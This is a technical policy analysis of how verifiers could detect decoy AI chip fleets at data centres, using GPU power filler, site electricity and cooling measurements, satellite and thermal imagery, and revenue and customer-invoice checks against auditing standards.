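Meta chose a filler that runs all the time but backs off wherever it detects that the training job is competing with it. It draws nearly 800 watts on a GB200 and slows training by less than 3%. In a test on a very large training cluster, it completely removed the training rhythm from the power record. Filler is therefore another innocent reason a declared training run might show no rhythm.

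The GB200 can also smooth its own power draw. The operator sets a minimum of up to 90% of the chip's rated power, and the chip stays at that level during pauses in work. If no work arrives within a set time, the power ramps down. Choukse and colleagues simulated a 90% minimum on the power record of a real training run and found that it increased total energy use by 10.5%.

The increase is modest because the pauses take up little of the run. If a chip runs at full power 85% of the time and at 30% of full power the other 15%, its average is 89.5% of full power. Raising power during the pauses to 90% lifts the average to 98.5%, an increase of about 10%. For a training job that averages 100 megawatts, 10.5% extra is about 7,600 megawatt-hours over 30 days, or $760,000 at an assumed price of $100 per megawatt-hour.

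Batteries or capacitors in the racks could smooth the power swings while wasting less energy. *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters* (BrijeshW, 2025) suggests using storage for the regular swings and keeping the chips' own smoothing for starts, stops and moments when the storage runs out. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) also treats software smoothing as only a supplement to other measures. Filler may therefore become less common as operators install more storage. The published accounts come from a few very large companies and don't show how many smaller operators use filler.

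Filler is a problem for a verifier who relies on power readings. A GB200 running only Meta's filler would draw about 78% of the 1,020-watt limit, so a training job that had stalled or never started could look fairly busy on a meter. The chip's counters might distinguish filler from training, because Meta's filler keeps the tensor units busy without using the chip's main memory, while real training moves large amounts of data through it.

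A verifier could also ask the operator to switch the filler off for a few minutes on some randomly chosen racks. A real training run would show its pauses again, and chips that were running only filler would drop to idle. The electricity company might object to doing this across a whole site, but a few racks make little difference to the grid.

### Where to set the thresholds

Any threshold based on these figures is a judgement, because none of the measurements included a known decoy. Low utilization alone seems to be weak evidence. A rule that flagged every site with less than 30% of its chip-hours in use would wrongly flag many of China's honest but empty data centres. Checking individual jobs has the same drawback, because 15.4% of long jobs in the university cluster spent more than half of their loaded time waiting.

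Idleness is much stronger evidence of a decoy when it has no documented cause. An operator that lacks power should have a connection agreement with a delivery date, and one with broken chips should have repair orders. An operator that lacks customers should at least have price lists and records of trying to sell its capacity. China's state planner has considered requiring a purchase agreement and a minimum utilization rate before approving new data centres, according to a person cited by Malay Mail. It wanted to prevent waste, but the same documents would help a verifier. An operator could forge some of them, so the verifier should confirm them with the electricity company, the repairer or the customer.

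A fleet whose load never varies also deserves a closer look, even if its utilization is high. Lei and colleagues counted about 4.6 million pauses of at least five seconds, or roughly 200 a day for each chip. A large training cluster might pause less often, and filler can hide the pauses from a power meter, but real jobs still finish, fail and restart. Several weeks at a constant load, with no failed jobs or gaps between jobs, would be hard to explain. An irregular load is only weak evidence of real work, since an operator can easily add irregular pauses to a synthetic load.

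A reasonable rule would be to accept filler if the operator declares it and it accompanies a real job. In the simulation with a 90% minimum, smoothing used just under a tenth of all energy, while in a fleet with a purely synthetic load, filler would use nearly all the energy spent on computation. A verifier could reasonably ask for an explanation if filler's share exceeded a fifth, a threshold high enough to allow for training runs with longer pauses.

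## Site electricity and cooling seen from outside

An operator controls the readings taken inside its servers, but it usually buys its electricity from another company and has to release the heat outdoors. A verifier may be able to measure that electricity and heat without trusting the operator's software. These measurements are good evidence of how much energy a site used, but much weaker evidence of which chips used it.

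### From the chip to the grid

Electricity enters the site through a substation, where transformers lower its voltage. It then passes through switchgear and backup batteries to a power distribution unit in each rack, which feeds the servers. Each server divides the power among its AI chips, ordinary processors, memory and fans. Power for the main cooling plant branches off before the racks, so it is measured by a meter at the site boundary but not by a rack meter.

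Different parties may hold the power readings taken between the chips and the grid. The operator has readings from the chips and servers, and from the racks if it owns the building. If it rents space, the landlord runs the electrical equipment, but *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* notes that landlords often know little about the power use of individual racks or servers. The utility owns the billing meter at the site boundary, and the company that runs the high-voltage grid can measure the power flowing into the substation.

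### A site with 10,000 chips

In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The server drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle and a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a language model with 13 billion weights.

A site with 10,000 H100s needs 1,250 such servers. To include cooling and electrical losses, the verifier multiplies their power by the site's PUE (power usage effectiveness), its total electricity divided by what its computers use. A PUE of 1.3 is a reasonable assumption, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives about 1.3 as the typical ratio of a site's total power capacity to that of its computers. If all chips are busy, the site draws:

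1,250 × 7.92 kW × 1.3 ≈ 12.9 MW

If all the servers are idle, the same calculation gives 3.0 megawatts. If 30% are idle, 875 servers draw 7.92 kilowatts each and 375 draw 1.86 kilowatts each, for a site total of 9.9 megawatts. The table compares these cases with other loads that Latif and colleagues measured.

| What the servers are doing | Average per server | Computers | Whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
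| Stress test on every chip | 7.97 kW | 10.0 MW | 13.0 MW |
| All training the language model | 7.92 kW | 9.9 MW | 12.9 MW |
| All training an image classifier, large batches | 6.26 kW | 7.8 MW | 10.2 MW |
| 70% training the language model, 30% idle | 6.10 kW | 7.6 MW | 9.9 MW |
| All training an image classifier, small batches | 4.68 kW | 5.9 MW | 7.6 MW |
| All idle | 1.86 kW | 2.3 MW | 3.0 MW |

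A site that draws 9.9 megawatts, less than it would at full load, may have 3,000 idle chips, or it may be running all 10,000 on a job that needs less power. If all the chips are training the image classifier with large batches, the site's total power is within 3% of what it would be with 30% of the chips idle. With small batches, an honest site would look as if more than half of its chips were idle.

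The stress test multiplies matrices continuously and produces nothing useful. It would raise the site's total power draw by less than 1% compared with real training, which is far too little for a verifier to notice.

Rated power is a poor guide to power draw at full load, as at Meta's site. The manufacturer rates this server at 10.2 kilowatts, but it never drew more than about 8.5, even when its CPUs were also under stress. A verifier who expected 10.2 kilowatts from every busy server would conclude that 27% of a fully busy fleet was idle.

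An unknown PUE causes a similar error. At full load, the site would draw 11.9 megawatts with a PUE of 1.2 and 13.9 with a PUE of 1.4. A site with a PUE of 1.4 and 19% of its servers idle would also draw 11.9 megawatts. The PUE changes with the weather too, and it usually rises when the computers are idle, because some pumps, fans and transformers use nearly as much power as before. The 3.0 megawatts for an idle site is therefore probably too low. If a third of the overhead at full load stayed constant, the figure would be about 3.8. (All of these totals leave out separate storage and network equipment, which could add over 10%.)

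Removing chips from an idle site has little effect on its power draw. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* reports that an idle H100 draws 72.5 watts, so eight of them account for less than a third of the idle server's power. If someone removed all 10,000 chips and left the servers on, the site would still draw about 2.1 megawatts. An electricity meter is therefore a poor way to count idle chips, and getting a signed reply from each chip is much better.

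### Spot readings, monthly totals and rack meters

A single reading from a site meter can mislead because the load changes as jobs start and finish. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* simulated a year at a site with room for 10 megawatts of computers, using measured power records from training and fine-tuning jobs. Mean power was 4.74 megawatts when an average of 60% of the servers had a job, and 5.91 megawatts when 80% did. The standard deviation within the year was close to 2 megawatts in both cases, so individual readings would often fall in the same range. Even with a job on every server, the site never used more than about 7.3 megawatts.

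A monthly bill averages out most of this variation. Over 30 days, the site with 10,000 chips would use about 9,300 megawatt-hours if it were always busy, 7,100 with 30% of its servers idle, and 2,200 if it were always idle. However, the site would also use about 7,100 megawatt-hours if the whole fleet were busy for 70% of the month and idle for the rest. The verifier can distinguish these two cases with hourly readings, which would stay near 9.9 megawatts in the first and alternate between about 12.9 and 3.0 in the second.

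Rack meters can narrow down where the idle chips are. The Brookhaven racks hold five servers each, so 10,000 chips would fill 250 racks. A busy rack would draw 39.6 kilowatts and an idle one 9.3. If the 375 idle servers filled 75 racks, those racks would stand out, whereas if the whole fleet ran at partial load, every rack would draw about 30.5 kilowatts.

The operator could still mix idle and busy servers within each rack. A rack with one idle server would draw 33.5 kilowatts and a rack with two would draw 27.5, so an equal number of each would again average 30.5 kilowatts. The verifier would then need a meter on each server. If the operator mixed idle and busy chips within servers, the verifier would need trustworthy telemetry. Metering every server at this site would take 1,250 meters, instead of the 250 needed to meter every rack.

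At Brookhaven, management software collects readings from the racks over the building's network, and can also collect them from backup batteries, switchgear and transformers. A verifier may therefore find many of the meters already in place. But an operator that runs this software could alter the readings, so a verifier would probably want its own sensors. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025) suggest that verifiers could add power meters and other analog sensors to existing data centres. They say engineers still need to develop, among other things, suitable sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures and better ways to predict a job's power draw.

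The utility's meter helps expose false rack readings. Suppose 30% of the servers are idle but the operator reports full load in every rack. The reported total for the computers would be 9.9 megawatts, the same as the utility's measurement for the whole site. That implies a PUE of 1.0, which would leave no electricity for cooling. A smaller overstatement would be harder to catch, because overstating the racks' power by 10% would imply a PUE of 1.18, which many efficient sites match or beat.

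### Heat as a second measurement

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling system offers a second way to measure the same energy. If water carries the heat away, the verifier can calculate the rate from:

*Q* = *m* × *c* × Δ*T*

*Q* is the heat removed per second, *m* is the mass of water that flows past per second, *c* is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree (4.19 kilojoules), and Δ*T* is the water's rise in temperature.

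With all chips busy, the computers in the example release 9.9 megawatts of heat. Carrying that heat away takes about 236 kilograms of water a second if the water warms by 10°C. At the same flow, the water would warm by 7.7°C with 30% of the servers idle and by 2.3°C with all of them idle. Many cooling systems slow their pumps when there is less heat to remove, so the temperature rise may hardly change, and the verifier has to measure both flow and temperature.

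Thermometer accuracy matters most at low loads, when the temperature rise is small. An error of 0.2°C in the temperature difference is 2% of a 10-degree rise but nearly 9% of a 2.3-degree rise. The measurement also responds slowly because the water and pipes store heat, so it can confirm an hourly energy total but not the second-by-second power changes of a training run.

In some buildings, the verifier can measure heat rack by rack. Each Brookhaven rack has a heat exchanger in its rear door, cooled by chilled water. Sensors on the door's water pipes could measure the heat removed, which the verifier could compare with the rack's electricity meter. The sensors would miss heat carried away by air that escapes around the door.

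Water use gives a rougher estimate at sites with evaporative cooling. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules. If evaporation removed all the computers' heat, the busy site would lose around 350 cubic metres of water a day and the idle one about 80. Actual use also depends on the weather and on how often the operator flushes out minerals. A water company may hold the record, in which case a verifier can compare it with the electricity company's figures. A site that cools its water with air alone has no comparable record.

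Fans and chillers (refrigeration machines that cool the water) also work harder when the computers produce more heat. But hot weather has the same effect, and some operators run several fans or chillers slowly rather than a few at full speed. Counting the running fans is therefore only a quick check on whether the site is doing much at all.

A mismatch between the electricity a site draws and the heat its cooling system removes would be useful evidence. If the meter shows 12.9 megawatts but the water removes only 2.3 from the computer halls, one of the readings may be false, or the electricity may be going into batteries or another building. If the readings agree, the computers probably used the energy. An operator could produce the same agreement with electric heaters, but an operator with genuine chips could run the chips instead. Heaters would help only if the chips were missing, and an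 operator without the chips couldn't answer a signed check.

Agreement between electricity and cooling readings doesn't show that the work was useful, because chips turn electricity into heat whether or not their calculations are useful. Even for real work, energy is a poor measure of results. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier for the same number of passes through its data, using 123 kilowatt-hours with small batches and 30 with large ones. A verifier who judged work by heat would conclude that the small-batch run did about four times as much.

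### Utility records and on-site power

Most published work on utility records is about finding secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100-class chips draw about 10 megawatts continuously, which is close to the example's 9.9 megawatts before cooling is added. A utility would notice a customer that large, but it could not tell from the load alone that the customer was a data centre, because smelters, paper mills, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines can have similar records.

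A verifier checking for a decoy doesn't have to find the site, because the operator has already registered it. The verifier only needs to know how much electricity the site used, but it needs the utility's cooperation to find out. A national regulator might require operators to let their utilities share the meter readings. A treaty inspectorate would have a harder time in a country whose government controls the utility, and would probably want its own meter.

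Public statements by utilities can help, but they often describe the power available to a site rather than the power it uses. In May 2025, the Memphis utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts at the site of its Colossus data centre and had requested another 150, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Of the first 150, 8 came from an existing substation and 142 from a new one. These figures closely match the capacities the utility had published for the two substations a year earlier, so they probably describe how much power xAI could draw, and a decoy fleet could have the same connection.

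Utility records are even less reliable when an operator generates its own power, which Koopmanschap and Barten point out is possible at any scale. According to Scientific American, xAI supplies its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis from gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. A verifier who asked only the Memphis utility for records could badly underestimate that site's electricity use.

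With a decoy, the more likely problem is that the operator gives a false excuse for its low electricity bill, such as claiming to generate most of its own power. The verifier would then need to meter the generators or obtain the fuel records. A turbine that converts a third of its fuel's energy into electricity would burn about 39 megawatts of gas to supply the busy example site, but only 9 megawatts to supply the idle one. The gas supplier's meter would easily show that difference.

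Counting the turbines would show only their capacity, not how much power they generate, and even the capacity is uncertain. When civil rights and environmental groups sued xAI in April 2026, they believed Southaven had 33 turbines. The state regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. The number may have changed over those weeks.

Thermal images can show which turbines are running. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned a flight over xAI's first Memphis site, and thermal images from the flight showed 33 of 35 turbines giving off heat, according to Gas Outlook. The images are strong evidence that the site was generating electricity, but they don't show how much each turbine produced or what the chips did with it.

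### Estimating capacity from the air

If a verifier has no access to meters, satellite images can at least indicate how much computing a site could support. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research organisation does this for large AI data centres. Its analysts identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and their fans, and estimate the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of products. They then calculate:

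Computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Site power = computer power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the site's total power capacity to that of its computers. Without better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

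At a Google site in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and used the model to estimate their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the maximum water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. Epoch AI converted this into about 212 megawatts of heat, using an industry rule of 4,396 watts for every 3 gallons a minute. The rule applies the heat balance, assuming the water temperature changes by about 5.6°C. The towers could remove less heat on a given day, because both the flow and the temperature change could be lower.

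The match is unusually good. Product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be twice or half the model's estimate. The model's results were between 77% and 118% of other figures, though Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit some of them. Epoch AI expects 80% of its computer power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the same error applied to the example site, an estimate for its 9.9 megawatts of computers could range from 7.1 to 13.9 megawatts.

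Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and so estimated 1.5 gigawatts for it, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, although each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Even a perfect estimate from visible-light images would give only the installed cooling capacity, because the images can't show how fast the fans are turning. The estimate can rule out a claim that would require more cooling than the site has. If a site's cooling could handle no more than 3 megawatts, the operator can't have kept 10,000 H100s busy there. But a site with cooling for 10 megawatts could hold either a busy fleet or an idle one.

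Construction is easier to check than operation. In April 2025, the company building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an image from earlier that month showed that even the foundations were unfinished, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Similar images would expose an operator that claimed to have run jobs in a hall that had not yet been built. They could also support an honest operator's claim that its chips were idle because the building was unfinished.

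### Looking for the other site

A decoy used as an alibi implies that the real work ran somewhere else. If that work needed 10,000 similar chips, the other site would also have needed about 10 megawatts for its computers, so a verifier might look for that site directly.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for finding data centres of about 10 megawatts if nobody is trying to hide the building. A data centre of that size fits into roughly 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building would be unusual. They cite a classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones, but one small test is weak evidence for a firm threshold.

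The operator could divide the work among smaller sites. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Splitting a training run this way would slow it down or require a different training method, but an operator that expects a satellite search might accept that. Koopmanschap and Barten also can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the operator deliberately conceals them. Failing to find a second site is therefore only weak evidence that the registered one did the work.

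### What thermal images can show

Thermal infrared images come closer to showing actual use because they record heat rather than equipment. Free images from the Landsat 8 satellite have a resolution of about 100 metres, so even a large data centre covers only a few pixels. HAQAST (2025), a NASA research programme on air quality, explored using them to assess the temperature of a data centre in Atlanta.

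In December 2025, the British satellite company SatVu released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5-metre resolution (SatVu, 2025). SatVu said that heat from the chillers and transformers showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. It described the image as near-real-time, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* noted that the satellite had failed in December 2023 and had probably taken the picture earlier that year. SatVu's announcement did not estimate the site's power use or compare the image with meter readings.

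SatVu launched a replacement, HotSat-2, in March 2026. The images it released in May show facilities in Cuba, India and Australia, including an Indian refinery running at reduced capacity, according to Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure*. The refinery example is encouraging because detecting a decoy also requires telling partial operation from full operation, but the interpretation is SatVu's own.

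Drones can get much closer if the verifier has permission to fly them. SynMax, which sells such monitoring, describes four 52-megawatt units at a data centre in Red Oak in *Beyond the Visual Confirming Energization with Thermal Intelligence*. Thermal images confirmed that two were operating, while drone images showed the other two were complete but not yet in use. Epoch AI also uses thermal drone images to help determine when data centres start operating.

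These examples mostly show whether a building is on or off, but an idle decoy is also on. At the example site, idle chips and their cooling would still release about 3 megawatts of heat, nearly a quarter of the amount at full load. The chillers would be warm, so an analyst looking only for signs of activity would probably classify the site as operating. To detect the decoy, the analyst would have to estimate how much heat the site releases, despite changes in wind, sunshine and air temperature.

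A verifier with access to one honest operator's site could test whether thermal images can be used to estimate a site's power use. It could take images with the whole fleet running, with 70% running and with none running, then compare the heat estimates with the electricity meter readings. The estimates would need to be accurate to within about 13% to distinguish 12.9 megawatts from 9.9.

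## Invoices, customers and revenue as a check on computing

A company that rents out chips bills its customers and collects payment, so a verifier can estimate how much a registered fleet should earn and compare the estimate with the operator's income. This check is crude on its own, because prices for the same chip vary widely and customers sometimes pay for chips they don't use. It becomes much stronger if the verifier can contact the customers.

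### Who makes each record

| Record | Who makes it | What a verifier can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase invoice | Seller of the chips or servers | How many chips the operator bought, and which type |
| Import declaration | Operator or its agent, for the customs office | When the chips entered the country |
| Lease | Landlord and operator | How much space and power the operator has |
| Electricity bill | Utility | How much energy the site used |
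| Usage log | Operator | Which customer used which chips, and when |
| Customer invoice | Operator | The hours and price charged |
| Bank statement | Bank | Who paid, and how much |
| Tax return | Operator, for the tax authority | Total revenue, and often the value of the chips |

Only the usage logs and invoices link money to particular chips, and the operator writes both. But a real customer has its own copy of the invoice, its own payment records and perhaps the results of the work. A verifier who gets these directly from the customer no longer depends on the operator.

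A bank statement comes from an outsider, but it shows only that money moved, not why. Tax returns are slightly reassuring when they match the accounts, since inventing revenue can mean paying tax on it. (A company that is making a loss may owe no tax on its profits either way.)

Idle chips should also affect the balance sheet. IAS 36, the international accounting standard on assets that lose value, lists an asset becoming idle as a sign that it may be worth less than its recorded value. An operator that tells a verifier it can't find customers should have told its auditor the same thing. If its accounts still show thousands of idle chips at full value, the verifier should ask the operator to explain.

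### Expected revenue from 10,000 chips

Over any period, the expected revenue *R* is:

*R* = *N* × *H* × *s* × *p*

*N* is the number of registered chips, *H* is the number of hours, *s* is the share of chip-hours that customers pay for, and *p* is the average price per chip-hour.

In the earlier example of a site with 10,000 H100s, 30 days give 7.2 million chip-hours. Most on-demand prices for a single H100 are between $2 and $7 an hour, with a median near $3.39, according to Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, a guide that the rental marketplace Akash updated in November. If customers pay for 70% of the hours, which is only an assumption, the site should earn:

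10,000 × 720 × 0.7 × $3.39 ≈ $17.1 million

An honest operator might sell 50% to 90% of its hours at $2 to $7 each, so its monthly revenue could range from $7.2 million to $45.4 million. Many of China's half-empty data centres would earn even less.

Now suppose that a share *d* of the chips are decoys that the operator claims to have rented out, and the rest sell as expected. Revenue falls to (1 − *d*) × $17.1 million. The verifier can object only if that is below the lowest honest figure, which requires:

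*d* > 1 − (*s*₁ × *p*₁) / (*s* × *p*)

Here *s*₁ and *p*₁ are the lowest share and price that the verifier would accept as honest. If the verifier knows only public prices, the decoy share has to exceed 58%. The table shows how this threshold falls as the verifier learns more.

| What the verifier knows | Share sold | Price per chip-hour | Honest monthly revenue | Decoy share must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
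| Public prices only | 50–90% | $2.00–7.00 | $7.2–45.4 million | 58% |
| The operator's average price to within 10% | 50–90% | $3.05–3.73 | $11.0–24.2 million | 36% |
| Its average price to within 2%, and the hours sold to within 5% | 66.5–73.5% | $3.32–3.46 | $15.9–18.3 million | 7% |

These percentages are based on assumed ranges, and a trial on real accounts could well give different ones. They also depend on the operator's prices and sales. An operator that charges $7 an hour and sells 90% of its hours could turn 84% of its fleet into decoys and still earn as much as a cheap competitor that sells only half its hours.

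Nearly all of the improvement comes from the operator's own contracts and usage logs, so the 7% is realistic only if the verifier has confirmed those records with customers. If the operator has invented both a customer and its payments, the revenue will match perfectly.

The check also works only when the operator claims that customers paid for the chips. If an operator leaves 3,000 chips idle and openly lists them as unsold, its revenue will match its reported sales. The verifier then has to decide whether the lack of customers is believable, which depends more on demand for that type of chip than on the accounts.

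### Prices that change within weeks

The price a verifier uses has to match the date, the chip and the kind of contract. Tunguz reported that the market rent for a B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. An operator renting at market prices could have stopped renting out 53% of its fleet over those weeks without losing revenue, and a verifier still using the March price would not have noticed.

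Posted prices for the newest chips have stayed high since then. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) lists a median of $5.45 an hour in November 2026 for a group that includes the B200. At that price, the same calculation for 10,000 chips gives $27.5 million a month. But the group also includes the RTX 5090, a much cheaper consumer card, so the median may be too low for a fleet of B200s.

Long contracts keep older prices in the accounts. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents in the months before April 2026. A customer that signed a one-year contract before the rise could still be paying the old price in the autumn, about 29% below the new one. If its revenue were checked against current prices, an honest operator with many such customers would appear to be missing more than a quarter of its rented chips.

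A verifier could reduce these errors by using a market index that covers contract prices as well as posted prices. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly indexes for the A100, H100 and B200 that combine prices from large clouds, neoclouds and marketplaces with surveys of contract prices. Even so, an operator's own contracts are better evidence of what it should have earned.

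### What CoreWeave earns per megawatt

CoreWeave, a US-listed neocloud, publishes its revenue and its active power, meaning the capacity of the sites it has in service. Its revenue was $1.36 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Expands AI Cloud Infrastructure to 2.9 GW, Triples Revenue* (2025), and $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Energy Mag (2026). Dividing revenue by active power gives a rough benchmark for a genuine fleet.

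| | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.36 billion | $2.58 billion |
| Active power at the start | 470 MW | about 1,000 MW |
| Active power at the end | 590 MW | 1,500 MW |
| Revenue per MW, using power at the start | $2.9 million | $2.6 million |
| Revenue per MW, using the average | $2.6 million | $2.1 million |
| Revenue per MW, using power at the end | $2.3 million | $1.7 million |

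CoreWeave's revenue per megawatt fell by about 25% in nine months, measured against its power at the end of each quarter. The fall is much more likely to come from new capacity than from decoys filling a quarter of its sites. CoreWeave added nearly 500 megawatts during the later quarter, and capacity that opens in June can't earn a full quarter's rent. Measured against power at the start of each quarter, the fall is only 11%. For a fleet that grows this fast, the verifier needs monthly figures and the date each hall began to earn money.

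Posted prices would mislead the verifier even more. The example site draws 12.9 megawatts at full load. At CoreWeave's average revenue of $2.1 million per megawatt for the later quarter, it would earn about $8.8 million in 30 days, about half of the $17.1 million that the median H100 price implies. A verifier who judged CoreWeave by that price would wrongly suspect that nearly half of its fleet was a decoy.

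Part of the gap probably comes from large customers paying less per hour than customers who rent one chip for a few hours. CoreWeave also has to reserve more power than its chips normally draw, and it uses newer chips as well as H100s. For a company like this, a range based on similar companies' accounts would be much safer than one based on price lists.

### When revenue reveals little about use

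A company that trains its own models on its own chips has no customer to invoice for the computing. It may divide the cost among its departments, but those internal records are easy to change. Its income comes from subscriptions or advertising, and a successful model can keep earning money long after the chips that trained it are idle. Re-running part of the training is a much better check on such a company than examining its sales.

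State funding can keep a site solvent with hardly any customers. If the example site received $17 million in a month but $12 million was a grant, customers would account for only $5 million. The accounts should list grants separately. A subsidy is harder to notice when a state-owned company rents capacity it doesn't need, because the payment looks like an ordinary sale.

Customers who prepay for capacity pay before the chips do any work. Amazon's cloud division sells blocks of reserved time on eight-H100 servers for $47.757 an hour, or $5.97 per chip, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). A customer reserving one server for two weeks would pay about $16,000 in advance. The verifier should therefore compare each month's chip-hours with the revenue the operator recorded for that month, not with the cash it received.

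Free credits reduce revenue without reducing computing, because customers do real work and pay nothing. If credits covered a quarter of the hours sold, an honest operator's revenue would be a quarter lower than expected. The operator can explain the gap by listing the credits, but a dishonest operator could invent them, and there would be no payments to check the list against. The verifier would have to find the people who used the credits and ask what they ran.

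Revenue is the weakest check on computing when customers reserve chips, because they pay for a set number whether they use them or not. A verifier could confirm every payment with an honest customer and still not know whether the chips had run any jobs. Contracts of this kind could make up a large part of the market. According to The Energy Mag, CoreWeave had about $104 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of June 2026, or ten years' worth at that quarter's rate.

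This matters less if the verifier asks the customer about use as well as payment. A customer that reserved 1,000 chips for training should have records of the jobs it submitted, and these should match the operator's usage log and electricity readings. An honest customer that left its chips idle has little reason to hide it.

### Sham revenue and related parties

An operator that wants its decoys to look rented can arrange for a friendly company to pay for them. Accountants call the company a related party if one controls the other or they share an owner. The operator can supply the money through a loan, an investment or a purchase at an inflated price, and the company can return it as rent. To make 3,000 idle H100s look rented at the median price, the company would have to pay about $7.3 million a month. The payments would be real, so the invoices, bank statements and tax returns would all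 agree.

*Stoneridge Investment Partners v. Scientific-Atlanta*, which the US Supreme Court decided in January 2008, concerned an arrangement of this kind. According to the investors who sued, the cable company Charter Communications was about to miss its cash-flow target in 2000, so it agreed to pay two suppliers an extra $20 for each set-top box, and they returned the money by buying advertising from Charter. This allegedly inflated Charter's revenue and cash flow by about $17 million. The investors also alleged that the companies backdated contracts so that Charter's auditor would treat the two sides of the exchange as unrelated.

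The court had to assume that this account was true, and ruled only that the investors could not sue the suppliers, because they had not relied on anything the suppliers did. The case is still a useful warning for verifiers, because the customers were well-known companies with no shared owner and each contract looked normal by itself. Only someone who compared the purchases with the sales could see that the deals were circular.

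Auditors have a standard way of comparing accounts with physical facts. ISA 520, the international auditing standard on analytical procedures, covers comparisons between financial and non-financial data, and AS 2305 does the same for audits of companies listed in the United States. Under ISA 520, an auditor who relies on such a comparison works as follows:

1. Decide whether the relationship is predictable enough to be useful.
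2. Assess how reliable the underlying data are, including who produced them.
3. Calculate an expected amount that is precise enough to reveal a serious error.
4. Decide how large a difference to accept without further investigation.

The guidance to the standard gives the example of an auditor predicting a block of flats' rental income from the rents, the number of flats and the vacancy rate. An auditor can predict a chip fleet's income in the same way, but the result is less reliable because chip rental prices are more likely than flat rents to change sharply within weeks, and a visitor can tell more easily whether a flat is occupied than whether a chip is in use.

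Auditors also write directly to customers and ask them to confirm what they owe or what they agreed to. ISA 505, the standard on these confirmations, requires the auditor to control the requests so that the company under audit can't intercept them or write the replies. A verifier should likewise find each customer's address independently. It should also ask about side agreements, since a related party would confirm an invoice it had agreed to pay.

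A site that rents to large customers may have only a few dozen of them, in which case the verifier can contact them all. Otherwise, it should pick chip-hours at random from those sold and contact the customers who bought them, rather than pick names from the customer list. If one sham customer accounts for 30% of the hours and 99 small ones for the rest, five random names would include the sham customer 5% of the time, while five random chip-hours would lead to it 83% of the time.

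Tracing the cash addresses the weakness of confirmations. The verifier looks at where the customer's money came from and whether the operator, its owners or its suppliers paid the customer a similar amount. This is easiest when the money stays within one country's banks. If it passes through several countries, the verifier may need help from each government, and the customer may have mixed it with money from real business.

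The customer's business is often the best clue. Renting 3,000 H100s at the median price costs nearly $90 million a year. A company that spends that much should have investors or sales, engineers, and a product or other result from the computing. If it has four employees and no product, the verifier should ask what it needed the chips for. A related party with a real AI product is much less suspicious, and investors in this industry often do business with companies they own shares in.

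A clean audit may not show whether a chip fleet is a decoy. Auditors check whether the accounts are fair, and income from a real customer is genuine even if that customer reserved chips and left them idle. A verifier should therefore use the auditor's evidence, such as confirmations and contracts, rather than rely on the auditor's opinion alone.

Some operators now have another reason to invent customers. In November 2026, Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. If the limit applies to revenue, an operator that earns $10 million a month from Chinese customers needs at least $10.4 million from others. An operator that earns only $4 million from others must turn away Chinese customers or find more non-Chinese ones. It could appear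 to comply by inventing a non-Chinese customer for idle chips.

### Customer records under US export rules

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of using cloud companies as record keepers for regulators. US export rules now require some of the records a verifier would need, but they are meant to find forbidden customers, not missing computing work.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a special status for foreign data centres that the US government trusted with advanced chips. The conditions included meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards and having no military ties, according to a copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile. The bureau abolished the status in November 2026 as part of a new rule on remote access, so a verifier can no longer count on it for records.

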